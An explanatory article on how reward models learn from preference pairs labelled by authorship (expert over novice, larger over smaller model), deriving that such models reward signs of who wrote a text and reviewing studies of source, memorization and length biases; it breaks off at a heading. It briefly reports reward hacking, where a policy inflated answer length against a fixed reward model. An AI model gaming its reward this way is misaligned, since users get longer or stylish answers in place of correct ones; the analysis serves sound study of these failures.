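# Credential-based preference labels: what reward models learn from expert-versus-novice pairs

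## Reward models, and labels set by who wrote the text

Developers train language models partly on comparisons, in which one of two responses to the same prompt is marked as better. They use many of these comparisons to fit a reward model, a second model that gives any response a single score, and use the scores to select or improve the language model's responses. Usually a person or another model reads both responses before marking one. Some dataset builders skip that step and mark a response as better because an expert, a human or a stronger model wrote it.

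Suppose a pupil in a tutoring chat works out 15 − 6 and answers 11. A novice tutor types "try again". An experienced teacher asks, "If you start at 15 and count back six, where do you land?" The dataset's builders mark the teacher's line as better because a teacher wrote it. Most readers would agree that it is better, but it is also longer, ends in a question mark, and sounds experienced. A reward model trained on thousands of such pairs could learn that a good reply deals with the pupil's mistake, or it could learn what teachers' prose looks like. Either lesson gives the right answer on this pair. The question is which of the two a reward model learns from such labels, and which a test made from them can detect.

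The exchange is invented, but it closely resembles real ones. In *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had experienced maths teachers rewrite novice tutors' replies in 700 real chats. They found novices telling pupils to "try again" or "double check" without further help, and they list asking a question among the experts' strategies. In their own chat about 15 − 6, the novice wrote "That was a good effort", and the expert counted down from 15 to 9 for the pupil.

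### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry formula

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. The definition does not specify where the responses come from. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, the rejected response may come from the same model as the chosen one, an earlier version of that model, a generator built to write bad answers, or people.

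To get from pairs to scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952 for ranking items that judges have compared two at a time. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives it in a few lines. Each item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Write each strength as $e^{r_i}$, so that the score $r_i$ can be any number, and divide top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$:

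$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give each item a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88%, and three points 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to every score for a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, even if that amount varies from prompt to prompt. We therefore can't tell which answer is better from a score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another.

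The reward model itself is normally a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into one number. Training adjusts it until the marked winners come out as probable winners. The loss for one pair, the quantity that training pushes down, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Training a reward model is logistic regression on the difference between two responses' scores. The loss is 0.13 if the model scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen response two points below the rejected one.

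The formula takes two texts and a label for which one is preferred. It has no term for how the label was chosen, so the same code runs whether a careful reader picked the winner or a rule did. This fits the derivation a little awkwardly, because the derivation starts from a judge who compares two items and sometimes errs, and there is no such judge when authorship determines the label.

### What developers do with the scores

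One use of a reward model is to score finished outputs. In best-of-n, a developer samples n responses from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. Sun and Shen (2024) stress in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, so the exact scores don't matter here. Tests of reward models also depend on order. The tester takes a set of labelled pairs and counts how often the chosen response gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50%. If the labels come from credentials, the percentage measures agreement with credentials.

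The other use is to train a language model, called the policy in this setting. In reinforcement learning the policy $\pi$ writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training raises the average score minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the policy's own starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

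KL is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference is penalized. The penalty matters because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, leaves out the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved the objective above for the best policy and turned the solution around, so that the reward appears as $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains is the Bradley–Terry loss with the policy doing the scoring:

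$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right)$$

A label in DPO data thus acts on the language model directly, with no separate reward model that anyone could examine first.

Reward hacking means raising the reward model's score without improving what the score is meant to measure. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) saw it after about 300 training steps against a fixed reward model, when the policy's answers grew to as many as 1,300 tokens (words or pieces of words).

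### Three sources of a label

In a blind judgement, someone reads two texts without knowing who wrote them and picks one. The ordinary pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues describe comes close to this, because one model writes both answers and human labellers say which they prefer. Since both answers have the same writer, the writer's identity cannot predict the label.

Preference labels can instead be based on written criteria. Someone lists in advance what a good response does, and the response that meets more items is preferred. In *MathTutorBench*, Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025) made training pairs for a tutoring reward model this way, favouring replies that probe the pupil's understanding and marking down replies that contain part of the solution.

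A credential label comes from who or what wrote the text, and nobody compares the two texts at all.

These kinds of label can disagree about a single pair. In the real 15 − 6 chat, a label based on credentials favors the expert's reply regardless of what it says. A rule against giving away solutions counts against that reply because it leads the pupil all the way to 9. A reader who doesn't know who wrote each reply would probably still prefer it to a bare "good effort", though one who cares a great deal about letting children find their own mistakes might not. Macina and colleagues use both criteria and credentials in one project, with criteria for most of the training and expert-over-novice pairs for the test.

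### Four kinds of credential

Expert over novice is the tutoring case, and the dataset that Wang and colleagues built, Bridge, is the standard example.

Some preference data for creative writing favors human text over machine text. In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) released StoryReward, a reward model for fiction. Its training data includes pairs in which a person's story is preferred to a language model's rewrite of it.

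Preference pairs that favor a larger model's response over a smaller model's need no human-written responses. In the Dolci Think DPO dataset, which *Olmo 3* (2025) documents, every chosen response comes from Qwen 3 32B and every rejected one from Qwen 3 0.6B, models of the same family with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters.

The fourth credential belongs to a demonstrator, meaning an expert or a stronger model whose responses serve as examples to imitate. The labels rank the demonstrator's text above whatever the model in training produces. Chi and colleagues did this with prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M-Clean, a collection of real chatbot conversations, ranking answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat above those of a smaller student model. The lower-ranked answers change as the student learns. An earlier method, SPIN, from *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*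 (2024), likewise ranks human-annotated answers above those of the model's previous version. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examines which student responses the teacher's answers should be compared with.

Researchers in this last line of work call the reward model a discriminator, meaning a classifier that learns to tell two sources of text apart. They want it to recognise the author. Once it can no longer separate student from teacher, the student writes like the teacher and has presumably acquired both the teacher's strengths and tics. This argument holds only if the match is complete, because a student that has copied only the tics is also harder to tell from the teacher.

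### The expert as author and the expert as judge

"Expert-labelled" can mean that an expert judged a pair of texts or that an expert wrote one of them. An expert judge reads both texts and may prefer the novice's. When authorship sets the label, the expert's text is always marked as preferred. Both methods draw on the expert's knowledge, but only the judge's label is based on a comparison of the two texts.

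In *Lecture 8* of a course on this kind of training, Lambert asks whether it is easier to write a good demonstration or to choose between a good example and a bad one. These are different skills, as many good editors are mediocre writers. An expert can also have an off day, or spend thirty seconds on a reply that a novice laboured over, and the label will still favour the expert.

Bridge uses experts as both authors and judges. Teachers wrote the expert replies by revising a novice's line that they could see. Wang and colleagues then recruited other teachers as judges and hid the source of each reply. Three of these judges rated each of 40 pairs on a scale from −2, for a strong preference for the novice's original, to 2, for a strong preference for the alternative. The experts' replies averaged 1.26. This is good evidence that credential labels are right on the whole, but the judges may still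 have preferred the novice's reply in some pairs, and those pairs would get the same credential label as the rest.

### Why builders use credential labels

The most obvious reason to label responses by who wrote them is to save money. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe for training language models, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to score candidate responses, which cost about $10,000. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, skipped the scoring and always labeled the response from the larger of two small models as the better one. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) gives a similar motive for SPIN, since human comparisons can be very expensive and SPIN needs only prompts and good answers that a developer already has.

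Whether preference judgements or expert demonstrations are easier to collect depends on what an organisation already has. Rafailov and colleagues remark that judgements are often easier, but a hospital already has its doctors' past diagnoses and a support desk has its best agents' chats, two examples from *InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024). With such records, producing the rejected half of each pair takes one run of a language model. The records are often private too, and a method without annotators lets their owner keep them in-house.

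Sun and van der Schaar also complain that human preference labels are noisy. Two answers from the same model tend to be close in quality, and people choose between them inconsistently. Labels set by a rule about who wrote the text are consistent, but not necessarily correct.

The practice is defensible because credentials often do correlate with quality. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their best dataset, it agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of pairs. GPT-4o is an imperfect judge, but a free rule that agrees this often with a paid one is good value. The support is thinner elsewhere. Xia and colleagues built about 30,000 pairs on the assumption that human stories are generally better, which they checked on 20 samples.

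Sun and van der Schaar favour learning from demonstrations, but they warn that a reward model built this way is "trained to differentiate the origins of various responses" and may learn to detect the demonstrator's choice of verbs or formatting instead of anything a user would value. They rate that risk as high when demonstrations are paired with the untrained model's own answers. They rate it higher still when the model has already learned to imitate the demonstrator, because the difference in quality has shrunk while the difference in origin remains. They see no such risk for ordinary preference pairs, since one model wrote both responses.

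## What the training loss rewards when authorship is the label

The risk that a reward model learns to detect who wrote a text follows from the training loss. Given unlimited data and a model flexible enough to give any text any score, the scores that minimize the loss on credential labels depend only on how often the expert and the novice would each write a given text.

### The best score is a log ratio

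For a prompt $x$, let $p_E(y|x)$ be the probability that the expert answers with the text $y$, and let $p_N(y|x)$ be the probability that the novice does. To make a pair, a dataset builder draws one text from each author independently and marks the expert's as chosen.

Now pick two particular texts, A and B, and imagine a dataset so large that they meet many times. (The prompt stays the same throughout, so it can drop out of the notation for a moment.) The expert wrote A and the novice wrote B with probability $p_E(A)\,p_N(B)$, and then A carries the winning label. The authors are the other way round with probability $p_E(B)\,p_N(A)$, and then B carries it. Of all the meetings between A and B, A wins the share

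$$s = \frac{p_E(A)\,p_N(B)}{p_E(A)\,p_N(B) + p_E(B)\,p_N(A)}$$

Let $d = r(A) - r(B)$ be the gap between the two scores. The average loss over these meetings is $-s\log\sigma(d) - (1-s)\log\sigma(-d)$, and its slope with respect to $d$ is $\sigma(d) - s$. The loss is therefore lowest where $\sigma(d) = s$, when the predicted win rate equals the real one. Solving for $d$ gives

$$d = \log\frac{s}{1-s} = \log\frac{p_E(A)}{p_N(A)} - \log\frac{p_E(B)}{p_N(B)}$$

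The first term on the right involves only A and the second only B, so one scoring rule produces the right gap for every pair of texts at once:

$$r^*(x,y) = \log p_E(y|x) - \log p_N(y|x) + c(x)$$

Here $c(x)$ is a per-prompt constant that Bradley–Terry scores leave undetermined. This rule minimises the loss on each pair of texts separately, so no other rule can achieve a lower total loss. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* contains a proof along these lines for a finite set of texts that both writers might produce. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) states the same result for expert demonstrations paired with a policy's own answers.

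A text scores highly if an expert is much more likely than a novice to write it, so quality raises the score only to the extent that experts write good texts more often than novices do. If both get the arithmetic right 95% of the time, correct arithmetic does not raise the score. If novices encourage pupils more than experts do, encouragement lowers it.

This comes from the labels, not the loss. *Mind the Gap* (2026) covers the case in which a judge compares the texts and prefers A with probability $\sigma$ of the true difference in reward. The same steps then return the true reward, provided the model can represent it. The only change is in the meaning of $s$, which is how often people prefer A to B when a judge supplies the labels and how often the expert wrote A when the labels come from credentials.

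The derivation requires the two texts to be independent given the prompt, a condition that Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, identify as the key to when Bradley–Terry fits. Two Qwen models that answer a prompt separately meet this condition, but the Bridge teachers don't, because they could see the novice's line they were revising. Pukdee and colleagues warn about pairs made by editing one response into the other. They prove that when the condition fails, training finds the scores that fit the actual win shares as closely as any scores can. In a synthetic test with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted win probabilities were off by 6.6 percentage points on average when the data broke the condition, and by 2.8 when it held. The log ratio is therefore only an approximation for edited pairs, but their win shares still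 reflect who wrote which text rather than which text is better.

### The same score in adversarial imitation

Sun and van der Schaar reach this formula from another direction. They want a policy to match a demonstrator, and for that they need the demonstrator's probabilities, which nobody knows. So they train a discriminator $D$, which takes one text at a time and outputs the probability that the demonstrator wrote it. With equal numbers of texts from each side, the best possible discriminator is

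$$D^*(y|x) = \frac{p_E(y|x)}{p_E(y|x) + p_N(y|x)}$$

where $p_N$ now stands for the policy in training. As the reward, Sun and van der Schaar take $\log D - \log(1 - D)$. Since $1 - D^*$ is $p_N$ over the same denominator, the denominators cancel:

$$\log D^* - \log(1 - D^*) = \log p_E(y|x) - \log p_N(y|x)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry result without the free term $c(x)$. Because the discriminator scores each text on its own, a score of zero means that the two authors are equally likely to have written the text. If the discriminator ends in a logistic function, as it usually does, the reward is the input to that function. Generative adversarial distillation, the teacher–student method of *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, doesn't need the conversion because its discriminator is trained with the Bradley–Terry loss.

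*TAD* (2026), a method for training robot policies from a teacher's recorded behaviour, uses the same reward formula and describes the reward as measuring "learned teacher-likeness, not ground-truth task success". A reward model trained on expert-over-novice pairs estimates the same kind of thing, though people usually call it quality.

### A marker against a correct answer

Suppose that a stylistic marker, say a favourite opening phrase, appears in 80% of expert texts and 20% of novice texts. The answer is correct in 90% of expert texts and 70% of novice texts. For each author, whether the marker appears has nothing to do with whether the answer is right. That leaves four kinds of text:

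| Text | Share of expert texts | Share of novice texts | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker, correct | 72% | 14% | 1.64 |
| Marker, wrong | 8% | 6% | 0.29 |
| No marker, correct | 18% | 56% | −1.13 |
| No marker, wrong | 2% | 24% | −2.48 |

Each score is the logarithm of the ratio of the expert's share to the novice's. Because the features are independent, their contributions sum. Having the marker raises the reward by $\log\frac{0.8}{0.2} - \log\frac{0.2}{0.8} = 2.77$, and being correct raises it by $\log\frac{0.9}{0.7} - \log\frac{0.1}{0.3} = 1.35$.

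A wrong answer with the marker therefore scores 1.42 higher than a correct answer without it, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a win probability of 0.81. This exactly matches the data, where the expert wrote the wrong answer in 81% of such pairs, but it is a terrible guide to which answer to give a pupil.

On fresh expert-versus-novice pairs, with ties split evenly, this reward picks the expert's text 83% of the time. A rule that checks only for the marker phrase gets 80%. A perfect judge of correctness gets 60%, because in two thirds of the pairs both answers are right or both are wrong, and the judge has to guess. The marker rule therefore scores 20 points higher than a perfect judge on this test, and what the reward model has learned about correctness adds three points to the rule's score.

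In 7% of the pairs in this example, the expert is wrong and the novice is right. The credential label favours the wrong answer in all of these pairs, and the learned reward favours it in 64% of them.

The reward for a marker also depends on who the novice is, even if the expert's texts and the marker's usefulness to readers stay the same. Suppose half of the rejected texts come from a second source that uses the marker half the time. The marker's share among rejected texts rises from 20% to 35%, and its reward falls from 2.77 to 2.01. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* gives these figures in a worked example where the second source is the student model's own recent outputs.

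Rare writing habits can also have a large effect on the reward. A phrase found in 2% of expert texts and 0.02% of novice texts adds 4.6 units, more than three times as much as being correct, but it decides so few pairs that it would hardly change an accuracy figure. Real texts have thousands of features, many of them correlated, so nobody can isolate each feature's effect this neatly in a real reward model, but training approaches the same quantity.

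### When the ratio does track quality

Pukdee and colleagues also run the argument backwards. Given a target reward $r^*$ that someone would like a model to learn, which pairs of authors would teach it? Their condition is

$$p_E(y|x) = e^{r^*(x,y)}\,p_N(y|x)$$

The condition is that the expert writes like the novice, except that better texts are more likely. If the novice is equally likely to write two texts and one is better by one unit of reward, the expert must write the better one 2.7 times as often as the other. An expert who also prefers semicolons violates the condition if the semicolons make no difference to readers.

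Human experts and novices are unlikely to come close to meeting this condition, but a language model before and after reinforcement learning can. In deriving DPO, Rafailov and colleagues showed that the optimal policy is the starting policy reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, which fits the condition up to scale and a term that depends only on the prompt. The log ratio then recovers the reward used in training, including any faults it had. Sun and van der Schaar similarly take chosen texts from a fine-tuned copy of a model and rejected texts from the model before fine-tuning, which worked better in their experiments than using the demonstrations themselves.

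Matching style has a similar effect. If both authors in the example use the marker equally often, its log ratio is zero, so only correctness affects the reward, and the reward ranks texts exactly as the perfect judge would. The reward model is better, but its accuracy on expert-versus-novice pairs drops from 83% to 60%. The match doesn't have to be perfect. If the marker appears in 55% of expert texts and 45% of novice texts, it adds only 0.40 to the reward, and a correct answer without it beats a wrong one with it 72% of the time. When the two rates add up to 100%, as they do here, the marker outweighs correctness once they reach about 66% and 34%.

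A builder can also restrict what the reward model sees. Wiliński and colleagues reduced each response to eight measurements (ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, five topic proportions, and length) and trained a discriminator on those. Its ideal score is the log ratio of the measurements, so a habit that none of the eight captures can't raise the score. The discriminator performed well, scoring a random demonstration above a random policy answer 83% of the time for responses meant for adults and 91% for those meant for children. When they used it to pick the best of 16 answers from a single model, a judge model preferred the pick to a random alternative in 54% of decided comparisons for adults and 63% for children.

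Wiliński and colleagues suspect that the 16 answers were too alike for any selection to help much, which is plausible. They also point out that telling two sources apart differs from choosing among one source's answers. The log ratio depends on features that separate demonstrations from a policy's answers, and these features may hardly vary among the policy's answers.

### Score gaps without a ceiling

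When the marker appears in 80% of expert texts and 20% of novice texts, it leaves some doubt about who wrote a text, so its worth is finite. It is worth 5.9 at 95% against 5%, and 9.2 at 99% against 1%. If every expert text has it and no novice text does, the log ratio is infinite, while correctness is still worth 1.35.

This happens because the loss on a pair never quite reaches zero. It is 0.007 at a gap of five points and 0.00005 at ten. If a feature gets every training pair right, giving it more weight always lowers the loss a little further. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove this for linear models in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. They show that no finite weights minimise the logistic loss on separable data, meaning data that some choice of weights classifies without error. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps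 to reduce the loss, pushes the margin of every example towards infinity. Their theorem applies directly to a linear reward model, because subtracting the rejected text's features from the chosen text's turns each pair into a single example.

The weights grow slowly, with the logarithm of the number of steps, so ten times as much training adds only a fixed amount. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) summarises an extension to homogeneous deep networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor, and describes margins that keep growing after the training error has reached zero. Developers stop after a finite number of steps, so the gaps are large but finite, and their size depends partly on when training stopped.

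The separability of real expert and novice texts depends on the data, but long texts are easy to separate in training. They almost never repeat, so each pair appears once, with one label, and a large model has many ways to fit them all. New texts can also be easy to separate. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* reports a run of generative adversarial distillation in which the discriminator ranked the teacher's response above the student's 89% of the time, averaged over 748 updates, even though the student had already been fine-tuned on that teacher's responses.

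When judges compare texts blind, their disagreement limits the reward gap between the texts. If ten people compare A with B and seven prefer A, the loss is lowest at a gap of $\log\frac{7}{3} = 0.85$, and more training won't change that. The size of the gap therefore reflects how much the judges agree. Credential labels have no such limit because nobody disagrees about who wrote a text, so a gap of nine points may mean only that the authors are easy to tell apart.

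Developers can limit the reward by softening the labels. *TAD* trains its discriminator towards 0.9 for the teacher and 0.1 for the student instead of 1 and 0, which keeps the ideal reward between −2.2 and 2.2. This restricts how much a marker can raise the reward, but doesn't change which features raise it.

### Why simple features tend to come first

So far we have assumed an ideal reward model that finds every useful feature. A real one finds them in some order and may stop before finding them all. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) reviews the evidence on that order. Networks first learn differences between class averages, then how features vary together, and only later more complicated statistics. Language models follow the same pattern early in training, when they learn how common each word is and which word tends to follow which.

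Experts' longer sentences or more frequent question marks show up in simple averages. Word counts can't show whether a reply addresses the mistake this pupil made, because that depends on the conversation as well as the reply. This evidence suggests that a reward model will learn the style first.

Once the model learns one feature that separates the pairs, it learns the others more slowly. The size of each pair's gradient is proportional to $1 - \sigma(d)$, the probability that the model still gives to the wrong outcome. This probability starts at 0.5. Once the marker in the example has its full 2.77 points, the probability is 0.06 on the 64% of pairs where only the expert's text has the marker, so the model can learn little more about correctness from those pairs. If a marker identified the expert's text in every pair, the gradient would shrink towards zero on all of them, and a model could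 finish training having learned very little about correctness. Very weak novices make this worse. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that if all the rejected responses are obviously bad, the model may learn preferences about format but not subtle truthfulness.

The order of learning is only a tendency. The same review raises the possibility that networks favour patterns that are frequent in the data, and that simple patterns happen to be frequent. A reward model also starts out as a trained language model, so it may already represent something like "this explanation is clear", and it could then learn to use clarity as quickly as length. Which features count as simple for a large pretrained model is an empirical question.

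### What credential pairs cannot settle

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) illustrates the underlying difficulty with an annotator who repeatedly compares a large red box with a small blue one and always prefers the large red one. Training a model on those choices can't determine whether the preference was for size or colour, and more comparisons of the same two boxes won't help. The ambiguity matters only when a small red box appears.

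Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) state in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that separating the causal effects of two features requires data containing every combination of them. They also tested what happens when some combinations are present but scarce. They took a public set of chatbot responses scored for truthfulness and instruction-following, set the true reward at one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and built training sets in which the two scores were more or less correlated.

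When the two scores were uncorrelated in training, the reward models got 69.3% of pairs right on new examples of the same kind and 64.5% on examples where the scores pulled in opposite directions. At a correlation of 0.9, they got 67.6% and 57.8% right. Accuracy fell by less than two points on the ordinary test and almost seven on the harder one, so a developer who ran only the ordinary test would have seen little sign of the problem. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call this a statistical problem that enough data would eventually fix, because the training data still included the rare combinations.

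More credential-labelled data cannot show that a reward model prefers the better text rather than the expert's text. When the expert's text is better, both preferences lead to the same choice. When the novice's text is better, they lead to different choices, and the label marks the expert's text as correct. Every pair therefore either fails to distinguish the two preferences or favours authorship, in the test set as well as the training set.

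A high score on such a test therefore fits both hypotheses, and a middling score doesn't show that a model judges correctness badly, since the perfect judge of correctness got 60%. Telling the hypotheses apart requires information from outside the labels, such as a blind judgement or a pair of texts by the same author.

### Markers that are part of quality

Some authorship markers are empty habits, like the opening phrase in the example, but many are also features of a good response. Experienced teachers ask guiding questions, for instance, and a guiding question is often the right choice. A reward model that raises the score of "where do you land if you count back six?" may be responding to signs that a teacher wrote it, to good teaching, or to both.

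Length raises the same issue. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) concedes that people often rate a thorough explanation above a short, vague one, so some link between length and preference may be legitimate. *One Bias After Another* (2026) sets a more careful target for answers to maths questions, which is that length may affect a reward model's scores overall but should make no difference between equally correct answers.

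Credential labels can make a reward model overvalue guiding questions. Suppose blind readers compare two replies that differ only in whether they contain a guiding question, and 70% prefer the one that does. The question is then worth 0.85 units of reward. If 80% of expert replies and 20% of novice replies contain one, the credential reward gives it 2.77 units, as though 94% of readers preferred it. The question deserves some reward, but this is more than three times too much, enough to rank a reply with a good question and a false statement above a correct reply without a question. Removing all credit for questions would undervalue them.

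The right reward for a feature also varies with the situation. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that the ideal conciseness differs between a summary and a piece of creative writing. Similarly, a question that helps a pupil who is stuck on 15 − 6 may only annoy one who has finished and wants to know if 9 is right. The log ratio is specific to each prompt, so it can reflect such differences, but only as far as experts and novices behave differently in the two situations. The question "Does that make sense?" also earns a reward if experts ask it more often than novices, whether or not it helps pupils subtract.

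## Length, formatting and source identity as learned shortcuts

Reward models trained on judges' comparisons learn from limited data and end up scoring some writers above others, though an ideal model would gain nothing from recognising who wrote which text. They also reward jargon, vagueness and a confident tone more than they should. Models learn these biases from ordinary preference data, where the label doesn't depend on authorship, so the biases are a baseline for comparison with models trained on credential-labelled data.

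### Counterfactual memorization

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, tried to separate the general rules a reward model learns from the individual pairs it memorises. They trained the same model many times on different subsets of a dataset and recorded, for every pair, the probability it gave to the response that a person had chosen. Counterfactual memorization is the average of that probability over the runs that included the pair, minus the average over the runs that left it out:

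$$\text{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_c \succ y_r) \mid \text{pair in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_c \succ y_r) \mid \text{pair held out}\big]$$

Suppose a pair gets 0.95 when the model has trained on it and 0.90 when it hasn't. Its memorization score is the difference, which is only 0.05 because the model's general rules already favour the right response. A pair that gets 0.90 and 0.30 has a memorization score of 0.60. The general rules favour the wrong response, and the model gets the pair right only after training on it. Pairs with high scores are exceptions to the model's rules, so they help to show what those rules are.

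Verhoeven and colleagues used 25 random subsets of each of two datasets, and each pair appeared in 20 of the 25. In the first dataset, PRISM, about 1,400 people in 38 countries chatted with language models and rated the responses from 1 to 100. In the opening turn of each conversation, they saw up to four responses drawn from a pool of 21 models. The second dataset, Community, contains choices among four responses, all from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. A reward model can therefore use the identity of the model that wrote a response as a shortcut in PRISM but not in Community.

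To find the rules, they described each response by 84 measured features, such as length, politeness and whether it refused the request, and added the datasets' own records, including which model wrote it. They then trained a small neural network to predict from these descriptions how well the reward models would do on a pair. Shapley values, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs, showed how far each group of features moved the prediction on average. These are the figures for PRISM:

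| Group of features | Pair in training | Pair held out | Memorization score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote each response | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| How strongly the person preferred one response | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Compliance, refusal and similar behaviour | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Politeness | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

### The writer as a clue to quality

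The writer's identity has the largest figure in every column. The reward models never saw the writers' names, so they must have relied on differences in the text. They did badly on held-out pairs in which a person had preferred a low-scoring writer's response, but much better on such pairs after training on them. Performance also dropped when the same model had written both responses, even on pairs from the training data.

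The models that scored well were mostly the ones people liked, with a rank correlation between 0.81 and 0.85 across the 21 models. Recognising the source is therefore a sensible shortcut for this dataset. If people prefer one model's responses to another's 75% of the time, a reward model that recognises which model wrote each response gets 75% of those pairs right without judging their content. But it has learned nothing about the other 25%, and nothing that would help it choose among a single policy's responses.

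It is hard to say how much of this is a shortcut. Better models presumably write better answers in ways that the 84 features miss, and any such advantage would appear as an effect of the writer's identity. Verhoeven and colleagues stress that their findings are associations, not causes. The main runs also used a small reward model, built on Llama-3.2-1B, which agreed with people on only 63% of held-out PRISM pairs, and each held-out probability averages only five runs. A scaled-down repeat with a 3-billion-parameter model gave strongly correlated results, and the writer's identity was again among the best predictors of memorization.

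The second row of the table is consistent with a loss that keeps falling as the score gap widens. The reward models apparently used much of their capacity for memorization on pairs where the person's preference was already strong. In PRISM, Verhoeven and colleagues had included preference strength in the training objective, which would encourage this. But they found the same pattern in Community, where the objective did not include preference strength.

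Community also found that the reward models had learned something about who labelled the pairs. The models did much worse on held-out pairs from people with at most a secondary education. These people's English was no weaker than other users', and they talked about the same topics, but almost all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Something about that wave evidently carried over into the prompts and choices, and the reward models memorised it although they were given no information about the users.

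### Preferences that quality does not explain

*CHARM* (2025) compares the scores that five popular reward models give language models with human ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with language models and rank their responses. If reward models favoured certain language models only because they wrote better responses, the scores would follow the ratings. Language models with higher ratings generally did get higher scores, but some scored higher than their ratings justified, a pattern that *CHARM* calls model preference bias.

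Part of the explanation may be the language model that a reward model is built from. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found that a reward model tends to favour text from that language model. They had eight language models answer 977 prompts, then ranked the eight answers with reward models built from Tulu, Llama and Qwen. Reward models built from Tulu ranked Tulu's answers higher than the other reward models did, and the same held for Llama and Qwen. Every reward model ranked the same answers, so differences in answer quality can't explain this.

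The preference was slight but statistically significant, and it persisted when Malik and colleagues compared only reward models with the same training data. The training data also had an effect. One of their two training collections included responses from a Tulu model, and reward models trained on it ranked Tulu's answers higher than those trained on the other collection did. A preference for one source can therefore come from the labelled pairs or from the base model.

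*One Bias After Another* measured the same tendency more finely. For each of 4,800 responses, it calculated how much more probable the text was under one language model than under a panel of others, which indicates how typical the text is of that model's style. It did this for ten language models and correlated the results with the scores of five reward models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4. The paper roughly estimates that the style of a single language model can account for 4 to 16% of the variation in how a reward model ranks responses. The measurement doesn't control for quality, so a style might score well because it belongs to a good model. This is less of a concern for the comparison by Malik and colleagues.

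### Length, in both directions

The length figure in PRISM rises from 0.15 on pairs the reward models were trained on to 0.36 on pairs they weren't. Verhoeven and colleagues call this overgeneralisation. In training, the models memorise the cases where a person preferred the shorter or simpler response, and on new pairs they default to the rule that longer is better. A second analysis, which used features learned by a network instead of the 84 features, was consistent with this. The PRISM pairs with the highest memorisation scores tended to have short preferred responses, some of them a single word.

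Singhal, Goyal and colleagues documented in *A Long Way to Go* (2024) that longer responses tend to win in preference datasets, and this is now well known. Some developers have since started curating their data to counter it, with mixed results. The test in *One Bias After Another* uses school maths problems, each with a correct answer of about 171 words, a wrong answer of about 184 words, and a padded version of the correct answer of about 477 words.

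For all five reward models, padding the correct answer changed how often they preferred it to the wrong one. The oldest, built on the DeBERTa model, did no better than chance when the answers had normal lengths but usually picked the correct answer when it was padded. Several of the newer ones, trained on data chosen to remove the bias toward long answers, were instead biased against them and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one.

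### Jargon and vagueness

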